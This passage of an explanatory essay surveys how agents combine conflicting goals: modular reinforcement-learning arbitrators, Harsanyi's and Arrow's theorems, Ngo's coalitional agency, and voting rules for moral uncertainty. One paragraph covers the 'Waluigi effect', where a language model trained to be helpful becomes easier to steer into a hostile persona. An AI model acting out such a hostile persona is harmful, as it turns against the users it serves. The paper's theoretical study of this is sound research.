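|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the carrot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Both modules score waiting at 0.9, because each module's score is calculated as if the next action will be the best one for its own goal. The rabbit therefore keeps waiting, like Doyle and Wellman's donkey. A method called Sarsa avoids this by calculating scores from the action the agent actually takes next. The score for waiting then falls, because waiting only leads to more waiting, and the rabbit eventually goes to one side.

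Russell and Zimdars found that the additive agent reaches the best overall policy if every module uses Sarsa. This is because the expected total of several rewards equals the sum of their separate expected totals, provided that every module predicts the same behaviour. The modules learn separately, and the agent as a whole acts on one utility function, based on the sum of their rewards. How it trades off one module's reward against another's depends on the units of those rewards.

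The modules must also share a discount factor. Suppose the food module uses 0.5 and the wolf module uses 0.9, and a patch of clover gives a food reward of 1 and a danger penalty of 0.6. When the rabbit is next to the clover, eating it has a net value of 0.4. Three steps earlier, the discounted reward is 0.125 and the discounted penalty is 0.44, so the rabbit plans to leave the clover alone, but eats it on arrival. To stick to its plan, the rabbit would have to weight the modules by both its present situation and how long ago it made the plan.

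### Why no arbitrator meets every condition

Addition works well when one team writes all the modules and keeps their rewards on the same scale. Programmers who reuse each other's modules can't rely on a shared scale. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, used social choice theory to show that no arbitrator can combine arbitrary modules ideally. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list five conditions for the arbitrator. Four correspond to Arrow's: it must handle any set of modules and satisfy unanimity (the Pareto principle), independence and non-dictatorship. The fifth is scale invariance, so rescaling one module's scores must not change the choice.

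If there are at least three actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. If every module can have its own unit and zero, the arbitrator can use the scores only as rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies, as it does to Okasha's scientist. The additive rule avoids this result by violating scale invariance.

Programmers working separately can easily give their modules different zeros as well as different units. In a task that never ends, with *γ* at 0.9, an extra reward of 0.1 at every step raises all of a module's scores by 1. The arbitrator could multiply the scores instead of adding them if only the units could differ and no score were negative. But a module that penalises meeting a wolf can produce negative scores, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so an action that is terrible for both modules could win.

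### The rabbit and the rescaled wolf

Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of rescaling rewards in the rabbit's world. The rabbit moves north, south, east or west. When it eats, new food appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches it, the rabbit reappears in a new place. They judged each agent by a test score separate from the modules' rewards. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate swapping in a module written by another programmer.

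| Event | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum after rescaling | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds food | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

The researchers paused learning at regular intervals to measure the average test score per step. The additive agent settled at a lower score with the rescaled module than with the original one.

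The table shows why. With the original rewards, finding food is 1.1 better than an ordinary step and meeting the wolf is 1.1 worse. The two are also equal and opposite in the test score, so the additive agent was in effect maximising the test score on a different scale. After the rescaling, food is still 1.1 better than an ordinary step, but the wolf is 11 worse. The rabbit now gives up as many as ten meals to avoid one encounter, although an encounter still lowers the test score by only as much as one lost meal.

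So the additive agent still worked, but it pursued a different goal from the one the test measured. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the new numbers are larger, which is Hedden and Nebel's point about commuting times. The rabbit is too timid if the second programmer merely preferred to use larger numbers, but if the programmer meant that wolves are ten times as bad, the rabbit is right and the test measures an outdated goal.

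### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues had suggested putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge of the modules. Simpkins and Isbell turned this idea into an algorithm called Arbi-Q, in which the dictator is an arbitrator that learns which module to pick in each situation. The agent then takes the action that module scores highest. The arbitrator never uses the modules' scores, and multiplying all of a module's rewards by ten doesn't change which action it scores highest.

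Arbi-Q did about as well as the additive agent with the original rewards, and it did no worse after the rescaling. It learned to follow the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module when it wasn't. It did equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

However, the arbitrator needs its own reward to learn which module to follow, and Simpkins and Isbell gave it the test score. Arbi-Q's stability is less impressive for this reason, because nobody altered the arbitrator's reward, while the additive agent had only the altered rewards to learn from. If someone made the arbitrator's penalty for meeting the wolf ten times as large, Arbi-Q would become timid too.

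Arbi-Q therefore solves the programmers' problem of reusing modules, but it brings back a single overall goal. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this, explaining that the rabbit eats and avoids wolves to live longer. They advise programmers to think of the arbitrator's reward as the score in a video game. The modules are then skills for raising the score, much as a Bayesian uses prior probability and likelihood to find the most probable theory. An agent with fragmented values has no such score, and writing one would mean settling the conflict by hand.

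Even with an overall goal, following one module at a time can rule out a good compromise. Suppose three moves score 10, 9 and 0 on food and 0, 9 and 10 on safety. The second move is nearly the best on both, but Arbi-Q can never choose it because it isn't the top-scoring move for either module. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge this limitation.

*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) introduced an arbitrator that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each situation, then adds the weighted scores. Plain addition and Arbi-Q are both special cases of this method. The new agent performed well with mismatched scales in the rabbit's world and on a simulated racetrack. The paper also reports that earlier methods got much worse when the scales differed. This is expected for addition but surprising for Arbi-Q, unless the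 size of the rewards disturbed the learning. The new arbitrator still learns its weights from one overall reward.

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar design for movement. Four controllers (for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring) each propose a motion, and the agent follows a weighted average of the proposals. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce a single total error. Averaging proposals is riskier than adding scores, because if one controller steers left around a rock and another steers right, the agent may go straight into it.

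### Four needs in one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, found that keeping goals separate had advantages even where a designer could easily combine them. Their simulated animal had to keep four internal variables, such as its blood sugar, near a target of 5. All four started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Each of four resources, concentrated in different corners of a grid, replenished one variable, so if the animal stayed with one resource, the other three variables ran down. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

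One version had a single neural network and a reward that combined all four variables. The other had four smaller networks, one for each variable, and added their scores. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that suited the single network best, so that choice didn't favour the modules.

Learning agents usually begin with many random actions, to discover what is available, and gradually make fewer. The single-network agent did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single-network agents, or better, with only 1% random actions almost from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices provide exploration for the others. When the food module prevails, the agent goes to the food, and the water module learns about a place it would not have chosen.

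In a second test, they fixed the fourth variable at 20 halfway through the animal's life. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three variables stable, while the single-network agent did badly and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain part of this second result. If *d*₁ to *d*₄ are the variables' distances from their targets, the single network earned reward by reducing

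*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴)

Each module instead earned reward by reducing its own *d*². If only the first variable is off target, by 1, correcting it earns a reward of 1 under either formula. But if the fourth variable is also stuck at 20, *d*₄ is 15, and the same correction only reduces *D* from 225.002 to 225. The single network then earns about 0.002, while the first module still earns 1. To isolate the effect of modularity, one would have to reward the single network for reducing the sum of the squared distances, because the modules' rewards add up to that reduction.

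A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in various environments and finds that modular agents cope well as the number of needs grows. It attributes their robustness to the built-in exploration and more efficient representation.

In the 2022 experiment, adding the modules' scores worked partly because all four variables had the same target, starting level and reward formula. If one module had used units a tenth the size, its distances would have been ten times as large and its rewards a hundred times as large.

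Modular agents can also withstand some changes in reward. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), simulated robots learned to handle collisions using a reward that aligned each robot's interests with the swarm's. When the researchers switched to a reward based only on each robot's own interests, the modular robots performed as well as before, while a conventional learner did much worse. The researchers offer no explanation, and the reason is still unknown.

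### Replacing the sum with a vote

If the modules' scores aren't comparable, an arbitrator might count votes instead. With two modules, though, an equal vote ties whenever they disagree. In 2015 Zhang, Song and Ballard proposed giving a module's vote more weight if its scores differ more between actions, so that the wolf module has little influence when the wolf is far away. But multiplying a module's rewards by ten also multiplies its voting weight by ten. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) introduced W-learning, which has the same weakness. It follows the module that would lose most if another module chose the action, and scaling up a module's rewards scales up that loss.

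In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) let people outside the agent supply the votes. Their agent controls a simulated traffic light where two roads cross. When they trained it only to minimise stops, it kept one road on red permanently, since each car there stopped only once and cars on the other road never stopped. In the voting version, a separate network learns scores for each goal, such as shorter waits or fewer stops. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the junction vote for a goal.

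Under majority voting, only the winning goal's scores determine which road gets a green light, while proportional voting weights each goal's scores by its share of the votes. Korecki and colleagues report better overall performance across speeds, stops and waiting times.

Before weighting the scores, the agent uses a standard function called softmax to convert each network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This limits the problem of comparing goals but doesn't solve it, although Korecki and colleagues say it makes the goals comparable. Suppose the drivers split evenly between two goals. The first goal's network scores a green light for the north road one point higher than one for the west road, and the second's scores the west road two points higher.

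| | North road | West road |
|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Second goal | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Average if the first goal's scores are ten times as large | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The original scores give the west road the green light, and the rescaled scores give it to the north road. Majority voting avoids this change, because softmax doesn't alter which action a network ranks first. But majority voting makes one goal a dictator until the next vote.

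Dividing each module's rewards by their own spread removes the unit. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) does this to train AI models that answer questions about images, though its modules are parts of the model and not goals. It subtracts each part's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards by ten makes almost no difference. Applying the same method to the rabbit's scores in each situation would exaggerate small differences. The wolf module would have as much influence when the wolf was on the far side of the grid as when it was on the next square. The paper's method also still uses a hand-set weight for the vision rewards, which is an exchange rate.

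## Weighting and summing utilities: Ngo's coalition of goals

An agent that adds up scores from separate goals needs exchange rates between them, and in modular reinforcement learning a designer usually has to supply these rates. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a sufficiently consistent agent already has them, even if nobody chose them. His theorem is the main argument for merging all of an agent's values into one utility function. In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that such a merger loses something that matters by the standards of the separate values.

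### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose results depend on chance. Expected utility theory requires these preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous (a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference). They must also satisfy an independence axiom, which the cake example below illustrates. An agent that meets these axioms acts as if it gave each result a utility and chose the lottery with the highest average utility.

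Suppose that each value meets the axioms and has a utility function *u*ᵢ, and that the overall preference meets them and has a utility function *U*. Suppose also that the Pareto principle holds in a form that covers ties. The agent is indifferent between two lotteries if every value is, and it prefers one of them if at least one value does and no value prefers the other. Then

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *c*

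where the weights *w*ᵢ are positive and *c* is a constant that affects no choice.

Four jobs and two coin tosses show why. The agent's overall utility for job C is still unknown.

| Job | Utility for pay | Utility for meaning | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | ? |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coin toss between A and B gives each value an average utility of 1/2, and so does a coin toss between C and D. The two tosses are therefore equally good by both values, and by the Pareto principle the agent is indifferent between them. The first toss has an average overall utility of 2.5, so the second must as well. C is therefore worth 5, the sum of the overall utilities of A and B.

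The same reasoning applies to jobs with intermediate scores. A job that scores 0.4 on pay and 0 on meaning is, by both values, as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, so its overall utility is 1.2. In general, a job's overall utility is three times its pay score plus twice its meaning score.

### Where the weights come from

The weights of 3 and 2 came from the overall utilities assumed in the table. An observer could measure them in a real agent by finding the lottery between A and D that the agent considers exactly as good as B, which here gives A with probability 2/3. An agent that weights pay at 1 and meaning at 50 also satisfies the theorem, which gives no reason to prefer either agent.

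So Harsanyi's result can't help someone in one of Nagel's practical conflicts, who has no overall preference yet. It also doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, because it describes one profile and one overall preference and doesn't supply a rule for other profiles. The utilities also have arbitrary units and zeros, so an agent that wanted a general rule based on them would be like Okasha's scientist who can compare gaps only within each value.

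The theorem also assumes that each value has preferences between lotteries. Ranking jobs by salary doesn't determine whether a coin toss between $50,000 and $150,000 is as good as a certain $100,000. If it is, the utility for pay could be the salary itself. If preferences about pay are risk-averse, the utility might instead be the salary's square root, and adding that to the utility for meaning could lead to a different choice between two jobs, even when both salaries are certain. Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi on similar grounds, arguing that a utility function derived from choices between lotteries need not measure how good anything is.

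### Dividing ten cakes

Ngo accepts the mathematics but questions whether anyone would want to become such an agent. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the number of cakes they get, and they want to merge into a single agent. The arithmetic is the same for one agent with two goals.

Suppose there are ten cakes, and Alice gets *x* of them and Bob gets the rest. If the merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's a weight of 0.4, its total is 0.6*x* + 0.4(10 − *x*), or 4 + 0.2*x*. This is highest when Alice gets everything, and if the weights are swapped, Bob gets everything. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the agent doesn't care how it divides the cakes. But if even 1% of Bob's share gets lost on the way, the agent gives all ten cakes to Alice.

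No choice of weights makes the agent aim for an even division. Alice and Bob might settle for a fair coin toss, with the winner taking all ten cakes, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its results, because the utility of the toss is the average of theirs.

The independence axiom forbids this preference. Under this axiom, an agent that is indifferent between *X* and *Y* must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives *X* with some probability and *Z* otherwise, and the same lottery with *Y* in place of *X*. A strict preference between *X* and *Y* must likewise carry over to the lotteries. Let *X* be all the cake for Alice, and let *Y* and *Z* both be all the cake for Bob. If the probability is 1/2, the first lottery is the coin toss and the second always gives Bob all the cake. An agent that is indifferent between Alice and Bob getting all the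 cake must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving it all to Bob.

This axiom limits how an agent can rank lotteries that share a possible result, and it applies even to an agent with one value. Despite its name, it has little to do with Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The economist Peter Diamond made essentially the same objection to Harsanyi in 1967. An agent can respond in two ways, each of which gives up a different principle. The table compares three scoring methods, using the number of cakes each person gets.

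| Option | Equally weighted sum | Average of the product | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten to one person | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair toss for all ten | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Five each | 5 | 25 | 25 |

The second method multiplies Alice's cakes by Bob's in each possible result and then takes the average. It satisfies the expected utility axioms and ranks an even division above the toss. But Alice and Bob each expect five cakes from either option, so both are indifferent. The merged agent still prefers the even division, which violates the Pareto principle for ties. The third method multiplies the two expected numbers of cakes. It satisfies the Pareto principle but violates independence, because it ranks the toss above either of its results.

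### Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects independence and favours something like the third method, in which the agent maximises a geometric mean of its parts' expected utilities. (Nash bargaining, which appears in the next section, also multiplies utilities.)

The usual defence of the axiom is that if the coin lands on Bob's side, what Alice would have received otherwise never happens, so it shouldn't affect how good the result is. Garrabrant answers that rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness through an agreement, or even one they would have made given the chance. Alice accepted the risk of getting nothing in return for a chance of getting everything, and that is a reason to honour the result.

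An agent that uses the third method but doesn't remember the agreement can lose most of its cakes. Suppose the coin lands on Bob's side. Giving Bob all ten cakes scores 0, while tossing again scores 25, so the agent prefers another toss. It would even give up a cake for one, since a toss for nine cakes scores 20.25. It faces the same choice after each toss, so it keeps giving up cakes until only one is left.

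The economist Mark Machina had described a solution in 1989, using the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin to decide who gets the treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she refuses because the loser has already had a fair chance. This is the resolute choice that McClennen recommended to agents with cyclic preferences. It works, but it makes the agent's preference depend on what it agreed to earlier as well as on what can still happen.

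Someone who wants to keep the independence axiom can reply that "Bob gets the cake after a fair toss" and "Bob gets the cake because the agent chose Bob" are different results. An agent that gives the first a higher utility can prefer the toss without violating the axiom. This seems right about the mother, who cares about fairness as well as treats. But anyone who makes this reply is treating fairness as a third value, and so concedes Ngo's main point that a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't include it.

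### Replies to the cake example

Readers of Ngo's essay questioned whether Alice and Bob have any reason to complain. One commenter pointed out that if utility is linear in cake, Alice will trade five certain cakes for an even chance of slightly more than ten. Suppose the two have enough flour for ten cakes, and one of them, with equal probability, will turn out to need 25% more flour per cake. If they split the flour evenly, one gets five cakes and the other four, so each expects 4.5 before they know who needs more. An agent that gives all the flour to whoever needs less makes ten cakes for that person, so each expects five and should prefer this agent to an even split.

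Most people would feel cheated by that agent, but they also value the tenth cake less than the first. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, an agent with equal weights divides them evenly, for a total utility of 4.47 instead of the 3.16 it would get by giving them all to one person. If it gives Alice's utility twice the weight of Bob's, Alice gets eight cakes and Bob gets two. With diminishing returns, the agent therefore no longer gives one person everything, as long as the cakes can be divided. Diminishing returns don't help with a single treat or a choice between two careers. In those cases, equal weights still leave the agent indifferent, and a fair coin toss still can't be better than either result.

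Another commenter argued that Alice and Bob should toss the coin before they merge. They should choose an agreement to which no alternative is better for one of them and no worse for the other. If the set of such agreements forms a curve, they can reach any point on it by choosing suitable weights. If it forms a straight line, as it does with the cakes, they can toss a coin to decide whose utility function the new agent will have. After the toss, that agent maximises a single utility function and violates no axiom.

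Ngo replied that all this depends on ideal bargaining, but each party has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to provide its cake, and whoever loses the toss gains nothing by keeping the deal. An outsider could also exploit the merged agent. For instance, a friend of Alice's could sell it cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which could divert Bob's resources to feeding Alice.

How serious these problems are for a single agent depends on what its values are. Lying and broken promises aren't a concern when a value is just a ranking of jobs by salary, and a losing goal can't resist the result of the coin toss if a programmer has written that result into a machine. Ngo is thinking of goals that learn from experience, and he expects them to develop strategies for winning conflicts with other goals. People are probably somewhere in between, since someone who tosses a coin between law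 and teaching and gets law will still want to teach.

### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo therefore suggests that the parts of an agent should agree on a procedure for making decisions rather than on a utility function. He calls the result coalitional agency. A good procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. A familiar example is dividing a cake by having one person cut it and the other choose a piece. If Alice cuts, she can make sure she is happy with either piece, and nobody has to measure her utility.

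Ngo's list of simple procedures includes voting, choosing a part at random, letting one part delegate a decision to another, and giving each part its own type of decision. The last is easy to follow but can lead to a cycle, as in Sen's liberal paradox, which is why Doyle and Wellman rejected it. In his fuller sketch, the parts bet on a prediction market to settle what the agent believes, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on which goals to judge the plans by.

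Such procedures apply to decisions that nobody foresaw when the parts made their agreement, whereas bargaining over results requires an answer for every situation in advance. But a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, which makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict. Ngo hopes that the market's prices and the results of the votes can serve as the agent's beliefs and goals, but describes the work as vague and tentative. One commenter doubted that an agent needs to be built this way, since an ordinary agent could choose to consult its different concerns and act as their coalition would.

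### When the parts disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the parts agree on the probabilities. Andrew Critch, Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell worked out what happens when they don't. In their model, called negotiable reinforcement learning, parties with different beliefs design one agent to act for all of them, and no alternative design looks better to one party without looking worse to another. They found that after each observation, such an agent has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what was observed.

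Suppose two parts start with equal weights of 0.5, and the first gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. If it rains, the first part's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If both make the same forecasts the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. A part that gave rain a probability of 0 would permanently lose its influence.

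An agent has ten cakes to divide between its two parts, and each part's utility is linear in cakes. The agent gives all ten to the first part if it rains and all ten to the second if it stays dry. Each part thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects eight cakes. An agent that averaged the two forecasts and weighted the parts equally would value this bet the same as a fair coin toss for the cakes, even though both parts prefer the bet in advance. A single utility function with a single set of probabilities therefore violates the Pareto principle here.

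Ngo takes the result as a sign that bargaining between parts leads naturally to something like a prediction market. But the parts' agreement to bet rests on conflicting forecasts. They expect sixteen cakes between them when there are only ten, so at least one of them is wrong. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. An agent that notices it might do better to work out how likely rain is than to let its parts gamble on it. The arrangement also makes a value's influence depend on how accurate its forecasts are, even though accuracy has nothing to do with the value's importance. For example, a person's concern for their health shouldn't count for less because it comes with bad guesses about the weather.

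### Goals as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat beliefs and goals as the same thing. Each part of an agent is a probability distribution over results, and it acts by drawing a result from that distribution. The more a part favours a result, the more probable it makes it, and the utility of the result is the logarithm of that probability. Taking a weighted average of these utilities and turning it back into probabilities gives a logarithmic pool:

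*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ

where the weights *β*ᵢ add up to 1. The alternative is a linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves and so amounts to picking a part at random and letting it decide.

A part benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues proved that a linear pool can never benefit some parts without harming another, and that the same is true of a logarithmic pool of two parts if there are only two possible results. With three or more results, a logarithmic pool can benefit every part. Here is their construction with numbers filled in, for an agent that has two equally weighted parts and is deciding how to spend an evening.

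| | First part | Second part | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Cinema | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Gym | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Each part's average utility | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.56 |

Each part nearly rules out the other's second choice, and in a logarithmic pool a very low probability works almost like a veto. The pool therefore moves most of the probability of the cinema and the gym to staying home, which both parts like best. With only two outcomes, the pooled probability of staying home couldn't be higher than both parts' own figures, because it would always lie between them.

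The example also shows a weakness in this measure of benefit. If the first part stayed home every evening, its average utility would be −0.11, which is better than it gets from the pool. It gains from joining only because, in the model, it chooses at random when it acts alone, and a part that maximised its utility would gain nothing by joining.

Other results in the paper limit the idea. For some sets of parts, no choice of weights benefits every part. A part that benefits may also contain a smaller part that loses. And any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different parts, so an observer can't infer an agent's parts from its overall behaviour, much as in Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's model.

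Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's games. After developers train a language model to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. In the theory, a helpful persona ("Luigi") and a hostile one ("Waluigi") are two parts of the pool. If training raises Luigi's weight but keeps the overall distribution close to what it was, either the weights of other helpful parts must fall or the weight of an opposed part must rise to offset the change.

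A second theorem implies that developers can reduce bad behaviour more by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone, because bringing it out adds a direction in which they can adjust the model. However, the comparison sets the same limit on how much each strategy can change the model, and it doesn't count what it takes to make Waluigi appear. Lee and colleagues present no language-model experiments to support the theorems, and they acknowledge that the parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

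### Measuring whether a group acts as one agent

A group of parts can also be more or less unified in its behaviour. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a single agent to the extent that treating it as one, with its own goal, predicts what it does. The prediction must rule out some behaviour, because any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to everything.

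The group's goal need not be a weighted sum of its members' goals. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning. The critic's goal is to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to pick the action with the highest prediction. Neither component has the goal of maximising reward, but together they behave like one agent that does.

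The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to compare ways of combining preferences. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen likes some pollution at home but dislikes the world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The baseline prediction was that pollution levels would not change.

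| Voting method | Baseline error | Error when each country is one agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | 9% higher |

The first method picks the pollution level with the highest total utility and charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, giving them a reason to vote honestly. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's function, so here a country does maximise one utility function, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The remaining error presumably comes from the estimation.

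The median result is more informative because a country under median voting doesn't maximise a weighted sum of its citizens' utilities, yet one utility function predicts its behaviour almost as well. This probably depends on every citizen having single-peaked preferences.

The random dictator's poor score is relevant to the suggestion that Alice and Bob toss a coin for control. After a country draws its dictator, it follows one citizen's utility function. Before the draw, nobody knows whose it will be, and treating the country as a single agent predicts its behaviour less accurately than assuming that nothing will change.

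## Voting, bargaining and lotteries: an agent unsure which moral theory is true

An agent's values can also conflict because it doesn't know which moral theory is true. It may be 60% confident in utilitarianism, which requires it to produce as much welfare as possible, and 40% confident in a theory of strict duties that forbids killing even to save more lives. If moral theories are the voters, the agent's confidence in each one is a natural weight for its vote, whereas an agent torn between pay and meaning has no such weights. But confidence measures only how likely the agent thinks a theory is to be true, not how a gain by that theory's standards compares with a gain by another's.

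### Averaging over theories

The most popular proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The agent gives each option *x* an expected moral value and picks the option with the highest:

*V*(*x*) = *p*₁*v*₁(*x*) + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the agent's confidence in theory *i*, and *v*ᵢ(*x*) is how good the option is by that theory's standards.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule for theories whose values are comparable. In one of their examples, Sophie thinks eating chickens is wrong if they are persons, but isn't sure whether they are. Her doubt might be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before she could decide what to eat.

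Averaging also lets an agent hedge. Suppose Susan is unsure whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though she can be certain that it is wrong.

The formula requires numbers that many theories don't provide. Kant's ethics, on MacAskill and colleagues' reading, ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but doesn't determine which gap is larger. Other theories measure gaps but share no unit. Suppose a utilitarian counts years of good life equally, while a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, counts the square root of each person's total. Nine more years for a 16-year-old are worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, the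 figures are 9 and about 0.54. If the agent sets an exchange rate that makes the two values equal for the 16-year-old, they differ for the 64-year-old.

Even a scale that seems natural can let one theory dominate. A world's value is the sum of everyone's happiness under total utilitarianism and the mean under average utilitarianism. Brian Hedden imagined a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of happiness counts the same in both theories, the policy's gain on the total view is 12 billion times its loss on the average view. The agent should therefore adopt it unless it is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. If the scale is instead set so that the stakes are equal under both theories in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every real choice.

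Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that an agent considers very unlikely determines the agent's decisions because the stakes are so high by that theory's standards. Some people don't consider this a mistake, since a small chance of a catastrophe can be a good reason to act. But when an agent compares moral theories, the size of the stakes may depend on an exchange rate between the theories' units of value for which nobody has a good argument.

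### Following the likeliest theory

An agent can avoid comparing theories by following the one in which it has most confidence, but its choice then depends on whether it counts versions of a theory separately. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism, on which people should serve their own interests. If utilitarianism is split into ten equally likely versions, each gets 9%. The agent must then follow egoism, even when the act egoism recommends is wrong under all ten versions.

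Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that very few theories meet this standard. Suppose an agent has 2% confidence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, divided equally among 98 views about how much priority the worse off should get. If the agent might face a choice on which those views differ, they count separately at 1% each. Utilitarianism is then the agent's favourite theory, and the agent follows it even where it conflicts with all 98 of the others.

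Choosing the option that is most likely to be right solves this problem, because all the versions that agree support the same option. But this method ignores how theories rank the options below first place. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but knows that an acquittal will set off a deadly riot. The judge could also order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

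| Theory | Confidence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Both rules tell the judge to convict, although two theories with a combined 65% rank this last. No theory ranks a retrial below second.

### A weighted Borda count

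When theories only rank the options, MacAskill recommends a Borda count that multiplies each theory's points by the agent's confidence in it, a proposal he first published in 2016. Under this count, the retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

Majority counting would also choose the retrial, which beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count because of how the two methods respond to changes in the agent's confidence. In their example, a military commander with four options is unsure which of five moral theories is true, and then hears new arguments for theory 5. The weights below are proportional to the commander's confidence.

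| Theory | Ranking, best to worst | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

One majority method picks the option whose heaviest defeat is the narrowest. Before the change this is D, which loses to C by 10 to 6. Afterwards it is B, whose heaviest defeat is 11 to 9. But theory 5 ranks D above B, so the arguments in its favour have led to a choice that is worse by its standards. The Borda count moves from A to D, which is an improvement by those standards. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every method that always elects an option that beats each rival by a majority, when there is one, is open to this kind of reversal.

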